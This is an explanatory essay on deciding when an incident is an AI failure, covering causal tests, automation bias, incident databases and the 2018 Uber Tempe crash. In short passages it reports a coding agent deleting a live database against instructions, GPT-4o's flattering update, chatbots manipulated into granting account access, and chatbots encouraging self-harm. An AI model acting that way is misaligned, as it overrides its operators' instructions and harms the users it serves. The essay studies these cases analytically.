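# Deciding when an incident counts as an AI failure rather than a human or system failure

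## What it means to call an incident an AI failure

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm. For example, a driverless car might hit a cyclist, a chatbot might give a thief access to a customer's account, or a hospital program might send a sick patient to the back of the queue. A system is implicated if it played an important part in the chain of events, even if it was not the sole or main cause. An implicated system is not necessarily defective, as *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) cautions the editors of that public archive.

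"AI failure" is a stronger claim and harder to establish. Anyone who uses the phrase attributes the problem to the machine and draws attention away from the people who ran it, the information it worked from and the institution that installed it. That may be right, but the developer (who built the system), the deployer (who put it to use) and the operator (who was running or supervising it at the time) all have a stake in that judgment.

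### One patient and five places for a fault

In an invented case, a hospital emergency department uses a software triage tool that ranks waiting patients by how urgently each needs a doctor. At two in the morning an elderly man arrives with a fever, and a nurse takes blood. The laboratory finishes the test at 2.40, and the result points to a dangerous infection, but it does not reach the tool until 3.30. At three o'clock, without that result, the tool ranks him fourteenth out of twenty. The nurse, ten hours into her shift, accepts the ranking and attends to the people at the top. A doctor sees the man at five, and by then he needs intensive care.

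There are five places to look for a fault.

| Place | What it is | What a fault there could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained component that turns inputs into outputs | Given complete and current figures, it still scores a dangerous infection as mild |
| Surrounding software | The code, settings and permissions that connect the model to the ward | The screen refreshes once an hour and goes on showing an old ranking |
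| Data pipeline | The chain of collection, storage and updating that supplies the inputs | The blood result sits in a queue for fifty minutes |
| Operator | The person running or supervising the system at the time | The nurse knows a result is outstanding and does not ring the laboratory |
| Organisation | The body that bought the tool, staffed the shift and set the rules | The hospital puts one nurse in charge of twenty patients and has no rule about missing results |

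In this story, the data pipeline was clearly delayed. The nurse's decision to accept the ranking and the hospital's staffing may also have been at fault. Nothing in the story counts against the model, since its ranking may have been the best possible with the data it had.

Real hospitals have systems with the same weak point. The systematic review *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses* describes the Rothman Index, a running score of patients' condition that alerts a team of nurses at Yale New Haven Hospital. The score comes from the electronic record, so its value depends on other nurses entering their assessments promptly. A late entry is therefore a fault in two of the five places, the data pipeline and the staff.

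Such overlaps are common. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of incidents with AI agents (systems that act through tools such as browsers and accounts) into three groups. System factors come from training and design. Contextual factors include the task and the available information. Cognitive errors are breakdowns in how the agent interprets, decides or acts. Cognitive errors lead most directly to the harm, but they arise from the other two. In one example, which resembles the triage case, a customer-service agent usually gives accurate advice based on a customer's order history, but gives generic advice when a limit on data requests blocks the lookup. They acknowledge that system and contextual factors can be hard to separate, and advise analysts to choose the category that best helps someone find a fix.

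The word "system" is also ambiguous. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include data, human operators and workflows. Under that definition, most of what the table lists is part of the AI system, so "the AI system failed" can be true of an incident in which the model made no error. A newspaper reader will probably think that sentence refers to the model.

### Involvement, cause and fault

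Accounts of an incident tend to mix up three separate questions: whether AI was involved, whether it helped to cause the harm, and whether anyone is at fault. If the nurse had glanced at the ranking and then ignored it, the tool would have been involved in the man's care without contributing to his injury. If the delay had come from a breakdown that nobody could have foreseen, the tool's ranking would have helped to cause the harm, but perhaps no one would have done anything wrong. There can also be fault when the tool causes no harm, because a hospital that installs it without testing it is careless even on a night when every ranking is correct.

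Lawyers have long distinguished cause from responsibility. Antony Honoré, in the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, separates looking for a cause to explain an event from looking for one to hold somebody responsible. He writes that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. Employers are responsible for harm their employees do, and a person who causes harm by conduct the law permits may owe nothing. He adds that in modern law only human beings and bodies with legal personality, such as companies and states, can bear responsibility. The triage tool can therefore be a cause of the man's injury but cannot be legally at fault for it, and anyone who writes that "the AI was to blame" still has to say who is legally responsible.

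### The but-for test and the replacement comparison

The usual test of cause is the but-for test, which counts an AI system as a cause if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. Suppose that before the hospital bought the tool, nurses walked round the waiting room every half hour. Without the tool, the nurse would probably have noticed the man getting worse, so the tool counts as a cause.

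A different test, the replacement comparison, is whether a competent person or an ordinary tool in the same position would have caused the same harm. An experienced nurse in a back office, given the figures available at three o'clock, might well have ranked the man fourteenth too, and so might a paper scoring chart. If so, the error didn't happen because the tool was AI.

Both answers are correct, and they suggest different repairs. The but-for test shows that the tool displaced the rounds, a useful habit that the hospital could bring back. Under the replacement comparison, a better model would not have helped, so somebody should check the laboratory feed.

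The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose nobody at the hospital walked round at night, and the blood result arrived on time but the model misread it. The man would have waited just as long without the tool, so by the but-for test it made no difference. But a competent nurse reading the same figures would have moved him up.

Health services already use a human version of the replacement comparison. NHS England's *Being fair tool* includes a "substitution test", in which managers ask whether peers with similar training and background would have done the same in that situation. If so, the managers keep studying the wider system and pursue the individual only if they suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. The Nursing and Midwifery Council, the British nursing regulator, also reasons that if a comparable colleague would have done the same, there are likely to be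 wider issues to address.

The result of the comparison depends on what information "the same position" includes. An experienced nurse who receives only a row of numbers may rank the man low. One who can also see that blood went to the laboratory an hour ago, and that the result is missing, would probably phone to ask about it. A manufacturer will prefer the first comparison and a patient's lawyer the second. The comparison also leaves out scale, since a tool, unlike a single nurse, can repeat a mistake in every hospital that uses it.

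The but-for test is similarly loose. Michael Moore, in the newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, points out that the test removes an act without specifying what to imagine in its place. We might replace the triage tool with the old half-hourly rounds, a paper chart, or a rival company's product. It is also hard to prove what would have happened. Moore gives the example of a sailor who drowned when a life preserver was missing, where we can't be sure that anyone would have thrown it in time and far enough. Similarly, nobody can be certain that the tired nurse would have made her rounds, which is why the test needs the word "probably".

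The but-for test also identifies too many causes. The man would probably have escaped serious harm if any one of these things had been different: the result had arrived on time, the nurse had not accepted the ranking, the night shift had had more staff, the hospital had not bought the tool, or nineteen other people had not happened to be waiting. Moore observes that the oxygen over England and Henry VIII's obesity were probably necessary to the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but that we should hesitate to call either a cause of it. The test is useful for ruling out factors that made no difference. Choosing among the rest requires another principle, and accident investigators and courts each have their own.

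One such principle, which Moore calls the "aspect cause" version of the test, is to ask which feature of the thing mattered. Honoré gives the example of a motorist who injures someone while driving through a town at sixty miles an hour. The speed may matter to the victim's claim, while the fact that the car was a Mercedes may not. Similarly, the fact that the hospital used AI could turn out to be as irrelevant as the make of the car, while the fact that it ranked patients without their blood results is closer to the speed. The replacement comparison is a way to find out whether it mattered that the tool was AI.

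The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose the tool scores patients from 0 to 100 and marks anyone above 60 as urgent. With a sound model and a prompt blood result, the man would score 70. The missing result lowers his score by 20 points. Suppose the model also underrates infections in elderly patients, which lowers his score by another 15, to 35. Fixing only the data pipeline would raise it to 55, and fixing only the model would raise it to 50. He would still have waited in either case, so under the but-for test neither fault caused the harm, although together they did.

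Courts refuse to accept that result. The standard cases are two fires that merge and burn down a house, each big enough to have done it alone, and two huntsmen who shoot the same person at the same moment. A common remedy is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A factor counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some group of conditions that was enough to produce the harm, even if another such group was present. The late result, the cut-off of 60 and the nurse's acceptance form one group. The model's bias, the same cut-off and the same acceptance form another, so the late result and the bias both count as causes. Honoré records the objection that the test relies on dependable generalisations and that these hardly exist outside inorganic physical processes. The test is easier to apply to the calculation of a score than to a nurse's decision to trust it.

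Timing can change the answer. If the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives, only the first is a cause. Likewise, if the nurse had decided the order of patients before she opened the list, the wrong ranking came too late to affect her decision. Investigators can establish this only from a record of who saw what and when, so Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep activity logs that investigators can request.

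### Automation bias and the human check

The nurse could have overruled the tool, but automation bias is the main reason to doubt that the cause passed to her when she did not. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It takes two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission errors (following wrong advice despite contrary evidence) and omission errors (failing to act because the machine gave no prompt). The nurse's lapse has elements of both. The US health agency AHRQ describes the clinician's new role as that of a "final filter" and notes that over-reliance is worse under time pressure and heavy workload, which are often the conditions that lead a hospital to buy such a tool.

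Experiments support this, though mostly in artificial settings. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated how worried they were about a series of patients, sometimes with an AI prediction on the screen. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent, but badly wrong ones degraded it by more than 100 per cent, even though participants could also see vital signs, laboratory results and notes that did not support the prediction.

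Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. Training does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Those who received flawed ChatGPT suggestions still did significantly worse than those who received sound ones.

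Distrust of an AI's advice is not enough to protect people from its errors. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians judged AI recommendations on fictional patients. They trusted the deliberately wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, but still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong ones. This was a small pilot with a paid online panel whose credentials nobody checked. Because it had no group working without AI, it cannot show how many of those errors the AI caused. It does suggest that a nurse may feel uneasy about a ranking but never object to it.

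If many competent people would have accepted the same ranking, then by the substitution test the nurse's acceptance is a sign of a problem in her working environment, possibly the design of the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians access to ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with errors planted in the advice on three. About half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy record and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. A developer or hospital that leaves out such cues contributes to the human reviewer's failure to catch errors.

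Anglo-American law reaches a similar conclusion. A later human act can break the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm, but on Moore's account the later actor must usually have intended the harm or at least been reckless about it. Negligence is not enough. The nurse was at worst negligent, so her acceptance of the ranking would not by itself release whoever was responsible for it. Her failed check is still a cause alongside the earlier ones, because the man would probably have been spared if she had not accepted the ranking.

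### Three things "failure" can mean

Even after an investigator has traced the harm to the tool, "AI failure" is still ambiguous. The OECD defines an AI incident as harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system (quoted in Ezell and colleagues). Each of the three fits a different version of the triage case.

A malfunction is the plainest. After a software update, say, the tool sorts its list upside down and puts the healthiest patients first.

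In another version, the output is correct but the hospital misuses it. The developer built the tool to predict which patients will need a bed by morning, but the hospital uses it to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The man may wait until five even if every prediction is accurate.

The remaining version is the hardest to classify. Suppose the developer decided that the tool should treat a missing blood result as normal, wrote this into the specification and tested it. At three o'clock the tool did that. An engineer checking the tool against the specification will find no fault. The nurse, who reasonably assumed that a low ranking reflected the blood test, will say that the tool failed. They are applying different standards, and a company that says its system worked as designed has addressed only the engineer's standard.

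Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering to its users. According to the company's account, which Ezell and colleagues cite, several training changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. The fault lay in how OpenAI had combined the changes, and the company could not at first locate it. No single component seems to have broken.

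## How public incident databases decide

People who keep public records of AI incidents have to draw these distinctions mostly from newspaper stories, without access to the systems involved. The best-known record is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a non-profit archive that opened in November 2020. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Contributors send in news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors decide which describe an incident.

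### The AIID's five questions

Under version 2 of the editors' guide, which Atherton and McGregor published in October 2026, a report counts as an incident only if the answer to each of five questions is yes.

1. Is there a specific event, as opposed to a general risk or trend?
2. Is an AI system identifiable, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Is that system causally implicated?
4. Is there harm, or a credible near harm, to an identifiable person, institution or interest?
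5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

To decide cause, editors apply the but-for test to the system's "action, output, omission, or delegated authority". The list specifies what editors should imagine removed but not what should replace it, which was Moore's complaint about the test. In the version of the triage case where the model misread the blood result and nobody walked round at night, the answer depends on whether an editor imagines the whole tool removed or only its ranking corrected.

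This roughness may not matter much for the editors, who use the test only to decide whether to open a record. Calling a system "implicated" does not mean it was defective or solely responsible, and Atherton and McGregor add that it does not mean the developer broke the law.

An event counts as a near harm only if someone or something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't, because the safeguard worked. The guide also gives default decisions for some typical reports.

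| What the source describes | Default decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A collision involving an automated driving system | Incident | A definite event, an identifiable system and concrete harm |
| A paper showing that a class of models is open to a theoretical attack | Issue | A hazard that nobody has yet exploited |
| Employee data exposed through ordinary access controls in a company's AI programme | Left out | AI was the purpose of the programme, and no AI component caused the exposure |
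| Thousands of users unable to reach a chatbot | Left out unless serious harm follows | Lost service alone is an inconvenience |
| A fake AI video of a candidate that leads to an official complaint | Incident | Real political use, with reputational or political harm |
| An obvious parody that a satirist labels as AI-generated | Usually left out | No established deception or harm |

The employee-data example shows how editors are meant to apply the but-for test. Suppose a firm gathers staff records to train a model and leaves the folder open to everyone on its network. This doesn't qualify as an AI incident, because Atherton and McGregor apply the test to what the AI did, and here the AI did nothing. A looser version of the test would count AI as a cause, since nobody would have gathered the records without the AI programme. If a company chatbot had answered one employee's question by revealing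 another's salary, the leak would presumably qualify.

Other rules depend on what happened after the error. A lawyer's AI-invented citation becomes an incident once it reaches a court, but not if a colleague catches it in a private draft, even though the model made the same mistake in both cases. An outage counts only if it has a consequence such as interrupted emergency care or material financial loss, and Atherton and McGregor caution that even thousands of complaints do not meet this requirement. A record in the AIID is therefore much stronger evidence that something went wrong in the world than of how badly the model performed.

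An "issue" is a harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the category. The AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, but none documented a misidentification. Editors could have treated the system's existence as a harm to privacy, but checkpoint staff might impose much the same harm without the software, so the reports might fail the but-for test. Filing the reports as issues kept them in the archive without deciding whether they passed that test.

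### Lenses and titles

Atherton and McGregor also give editors three overlapping lenses for looking at an incident. Misuse applies when people intentionally use AI to cause harm, such as fraudsters using a deepfake tool that works exactly as designed. Security applies when attackers exploit a weakness or an unsafe permission, for example by persuading a support chatbot to give them access to someone else's account. Failure applies when a system does something harmful "contrary to the intended task or reasonable expectations". This definition includes both the engineer's standard and the nurse's, so a triage tool that treats missing blood results as normal could count as a failure even though it met its specification.

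Many of the database's records therefore involve AI that worked, so titles must not imply that the AI malfunctioned in every case. Their wording depends on the evidence. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for a claim in a pending lawsuit, and keep those words after a settlement in which nobody admits fault. If a company admits the event, editors can state it plainly in the title, but they stay cautious about a disputed cause. They can present a formal finding by a court or regulator as a finding. One exemplary title reports that an emergency bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell contained AI-generated legal errors. It names the document and the defect, and leaves open whether the software or the lawyers were more to blame. Editors also may not guess the developer from a system's style or popularity.

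### Looser and stricter links between system and harm

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with a looser test. It counts any event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, with no but-for condition. It records potential harms separately as "hazards". Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor as of mid-2026, roughly ten times the AIID's total.

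Language models do the classifying. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A news service, Event Registry, groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and passes on those with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small model (GPT-4o mini) reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
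3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the commonest label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another model (o3-mini) writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm from three articles, chosen by the rank of their outlets.
5. The same model compares the event with similar ones and merges duplicates.

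No person checks the entry at any of these steps. The label reflects how most reporters described the event, which may differ from what happened. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. The summary is written when the event enters the monitor, but accident investigators usually take months, so if they clear the AI, the original summary will probably stay the same.

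Human curators run the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). According to its definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), an incident is a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that comes to public attention and does or might do harm. The definition does not require the AI to have played a causal role, so the employee-data story that AIID editors would reject might well qualify.

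The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a stricter approach. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires an entity that suffered harm or a risk of it, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour. An AI system does not meet this test just because it was part of a larger system that caused harm. The paper therefore excludes the crash of a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017. The train ran on AI, but it crashed because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. The paper does count the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians.

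Hoffmann and Frase use a looser test, and state that the system need not have failed for a link to exist. They require only that the harm would not have occurred had the system been absent "or behaved in a different way". The triage tool meets this test even if its model made no error, because a higher ranking would have brought a doctor sooner.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these collections, covers only AI agents and some physical systems such as driverless cars. It drew 602 candidate events from 17 kinds of source and merged duplicates to reach 487 records. Each record needs a working link to a source and an exact quotation that supports the event. The registry has separate fields for causal role and for whether anyone suffered real harm.

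| Causal role | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 |
| The AI was the target | 69 | 29 |
| A human acted on the AI's output | 36 | 31 |
| Someone only elicited a response | 2 | 0 |

This division is more detailed than a yes or no on "implicated", and it separates the nurse who accepts a ranking from an agent that deletes files by itself. But it still records who or what acted, and the fault may lie elsewhere. A coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The code "agent acted" fits, but whoever gave the agent power over the live database also contributed. Kumar and colleagues accept this, and call agent failures "system failures" that combine the model's behaviour with credentials, tools and delegated authority.

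They also flagged 113 records, nearly a quarter, as having a debatable causal role. The share of agent-acted records with real harm is 33 per cent as coded, but it ranges from 27 to 42 per cent depending on how one assigns the debatable records. They declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

### Two schemes that name a cause

Including an event in a database does not establish what caused it. Some researchers have also labeled causes, and the AIID hosts their labels alongside its own records.

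Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, introduced a scheme called GMF, for goals, methods and failures. An annotator first records what the system was for, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from news reports. The annotator then records how it worked, such as with a transformer neural network, and the technical reason it failed, such as "distributional bias" or "concept drift" (the world changing after training). Where the reports don't give the method or cause, the annotator infers the likely one from expert knowledge and earlier incidents with the same goal. Each label comes with a passage from the reports, an explanation and a confidence marker. "Known" means near-certain, and "potential" means only that the label is more likely than average to apply.

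In the first trial, on 41 incidents, annotators marked 48.68 per cent of the labels as known and 51.32 per cent as potential. These figures cover goals and methods as well as causes. Goals made up about a sixth of the labels, so if all the goal labels were known, fewer than two in five of the others were. Annotators gave each incident an average of 3.78 failure causes, so a typical entry lists several possible causes.

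An early guess about one translation system can make the same guess seem more likely for the next, which is a weakness of the method. The "known" and "potential" markers show which causes are guesses, as long as anyone reusing the data keeps them. The scheme also covers only technical causes, so it leaves out factors such as a tired nurse or an understaffed ward. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives later.

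The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, can also attribute an incident to a person. As the AI Incident Database describes it, the taxonomy has fields for the responsible entity (human, AI or other), for intent, and for timing before or after deployment. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to fill in these fields for AIID incidents, and the model has to pick one value for each. For the old man in the emergency department, it would have to choose the tool, the nurse or "other", which could mean a slow laboratory feed, the hospital's staffing or almost anything else.

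According to MIT, the share of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Intentional incidents also rose every year, and systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of all reported incidents. Fraud and deepfakes probably explain much of the increase, so it need not mean that operators became more careless. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* advises treating such trends as illustrative until further study.

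### How well annotators agree

If two careful people read the same articles and name different causes, the label depends as much on the reader as on the event. There is little evidence on this.

The most direct test comes from MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 AIID incidents, using only the reports. MIT measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and larger disagreements lower the score more. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, conventionally called "fair" and "moderate". The reviewers then discussed their differences and reached a consensus, which MIT used to score eight language models.

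On the causal taxonomy, every model agreed with the consensus more often than the two humans had agreed with each other. This comparison favors the models, because discussion has removed some of the errors from a consensus, which makes it easier to match than another person's first attempt. The causal result is also based on only 30 ratings, which pool entity with intent and timing. On risk level, four of the eight models did worse than chance under the original instructions. Opus 4.6, which was not one of those four, reached the human level after MIT rewrote the instructions, but MIT tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents it had used to write them.

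A larger check, in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), had reassuring results for a different kind of label. Two annotators and a language model separately labelled how organisations responded to 300 incidents. Their agreement was measured with the Jaccard index, the number of labels two raters share divided by the number of different labels they used between them. The model scored 0.76 against one annotator and 0.81 against the other, higher than the annotators scored against each other. But it produced exactly the same set of labels as a given annotator in only about half the records. Responses are also easier to label than causes, because companies and regulators announce them.

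At CSET, two annotators classify each incident independently. One of their questions, listed by the AI Incident Database, is whether the technology can be directly and clearly linked to the outcome. They can answer yes, no or maybe. Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators disagreed more about intangible harms than about injuries or losses, and mentioned a Scottish football club whose automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. People would disagree about whether this harmed fans or only disappointed them. Better definitions and examples reduced such disagreements but didn't eliminate them.

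A second person checked all 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry but could see the existing labels. Kumar and colleagues therefore did not treat the check as independent, and they give no agreement score. That was the right decision, but it means nobody can say how often a reader who hadn't seen the labels would assign the same causal role.

### What a news story leaves out

Even perfect agreement among annotators would show only that they read the same articles the same way. The articles seldom contain the details an engineer would need to diagnose the failure. Hoffmann and Frase point out that developers rarely publish details of how they built a system, so reporters cannot include them. Aviation has a long history of mandatory reports with analytical findings, but Pittaras and McGregor had to work from public information.

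In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records do not show whether the agent's safeguards held. What access the agent had to its tools is unknown for every record. These facts would often distinguish a bad decision by a model from an integration fault, such as an overly broad permission.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, distinguish unavailable information from unattainable information. Logs that a company holds but has not released are unavailable. Information is unattainable if nobody recorded the inputs, someone destroyed or corrupted the logs, or a customer altered the system in ways its developer never saw. Mandatory reporting would release the withheld logs, but it could not recover what nobody kept. Paeth and colleagues also call causation unattainable, because nobody can observe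 what would have happened without the AI.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that an investigator inside an AI developer could find out, for example, whether the instructions given to human raters, whose judgments help to train a model, had led to biased feedback. Outsiders can see only the model's behaviour. But developers have little incentive to share such findings, so records held inside companies would not serve the public either.

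Missing details also affect which events reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel in which people must notice the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The report must then reach the database and fall within its scope. People have therefore already assigned blame before any editor sees the case. A fatal driverless-car crash gets through easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes may never do so because nobody suspects it. An event that people have wrongly blamed on AI can also get through, at least until someone corrects the story.

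Paeth and colleagues conclude that editors should work with uncertainty instead of waiting for it to be resolved, as people who report aviation and cybersecurity incidents have done. Under the AIID's current guide, editors can add an optional note that attributes the claim of AI involvement to a particular source or states that nobody has publicly identified the model. When later reporting undermines a central claim, editors should pause or revise the record. If the evidence no longer supports AI involvement, they may reclassify or remove the record.

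### Counting events without settling each cause

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to avoid some of these disputes when using incomplete records. Their framework, SORT, turns a vague worry into a countable question by specifying four things: the *subject* at risk, the *opportunity* for harm, the *risk event* to count and the *timeframe*. In their main example, the subjects are conversations between American users and chatbots. The opportunity arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a year.

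An analyst who chooses deaths as the risk event has to decide in every case whether the chatbot caused the suicide. The analyst can avoid that decision by counting the chatbot's replies instead, which still measures the dangerous behaviour.

In this example, the count also depends heavily on the rules for inclusion. A search of the OECD monitor produced 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, 1 individual case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. In the AIID, matches rose from 2 to 12, but the estimated number of harmful conversations they covered rose from 2 to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries that summarised broad claims accounted for nearly all of the increase in conversations.

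They therefore treated the database counts only as a lower limit, and estimated the totals from surveys, traffic data and OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT. By these estimates, harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations where such harm could arise rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The rate of harm fell from roughly three in five to one in three. SORT calls this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure grows while harm per exposure does not. The other patterns are "escalating", "concentrating" (fewer exposed, but worse harm for each) and "receding". Their calculation gave "mitigating" a probability of 58.6 per cent and "escalating" 9.8 per cent, with the rest unclassifiable. The calculation applies one company's figures to all chatbots, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in how its safeguards look.

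### Whether inclusion is a verdict

One argument for including events broadly is that it gives early warning. McGregor, Paeth and Lam compare AI issues to known weaknesses in software, which engineers should fix without waiting for a break-in. They also argue that where the law penalises companies for hiding incidents, a category that does not presume an incident occurred lets a company disclose first and argue about the classification later.

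Broad inclusion also spares editors a judgment they cannot make well. Mengesha and colleagues found that the great majority of AI deployments fall outside any incident reporting framework. An archive that waited for official findings would miss most incidents and would probably overrepresent countries with active regulators.

The objection is that someone who finds a company's name in an "incident database" may reasonably assume that its AI did something wrong. Kumar and colleagues concede that a registry can amplify contested claims and invite unsupported comparisons between vendors. The way researchers present these collections can reinforce that assumption. Kumar and colleagues subtitled their paper *Toward Preventing Repeated AI Agent Failures*, yet by their own coding no agent acted in 107 of the 487 records.

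Public incident databases do not claim to judge the incidents they list. Atherton and McGregor describe an incident title as a summary of claims that sources support, and "not a finding of legal liability or technical causation". This applies to the AIID's entries on Amazon's outages and on the strike on a school in Minab, where the AI's part is in dispute. Atherton and McGregor add that a company may appear in many records simply because it has many products. The OECD says it neither verifies nor endorses the news it collects. An identifier in the Agent Incident Registry means only that a report met the registry's evidence rule.

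This is a fair answer for a researcher who reads the methodology, but a weak one for someone who arrives from a search engine and sees only a title. Cautions inside the record help more, such as "reportedly" in a title, "potential" beside a cause, or a flag on a disputed causal role, but they are easily lost when someone turns the records into a chart. Such definitions matter more when similar ones enter the law. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" in defining a serious incident, and that an incident meeting the definition triggers a duty to report within 2 to 15 days.

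Anyone who objects to an entry also needs a way to get it changed. The AIID handles this through its rule on reversed reporting. Kumar and colleagues plan a corrections process independent of their employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the registry's data in September 2026.

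## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: how accident investigators divide causes

Accident investigators can inspect the vehicle, read its logs and question the people involved, while database editors depend on what reporters can find out. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates transport accidents. In 2018 it investigated the first collision in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian.

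On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her. An experimental driving system that Uber had developed and added to the car was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

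### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The system tracked her until the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car and safety driver |
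|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Vasquez has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The car comes out of a bend at about 45 mph |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
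| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The system plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The system detects an emergency and withholds braking; Vasquez looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to travel along the lane. Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was walking across the road. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so when it classified her as unknown and had no earlier positions to use, it assumed she would stay where she was.

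Even if the software had classified her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. Uber had not designed it to assign a crossing goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, so it could predict their crossing only by continuously classifying them as pedestrians and measuring their movement. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers, and some drivers told investigators that they had encountered jaywalkers on test drives.

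The NTSB's timeline shows a second fault besides the model's trouble with jaywalkers. A rule that belonged more to the surrounding software than to the model discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. With that history, the system might have predicted her path even while its classification of her was uncertain. The sensors had no reported failures.

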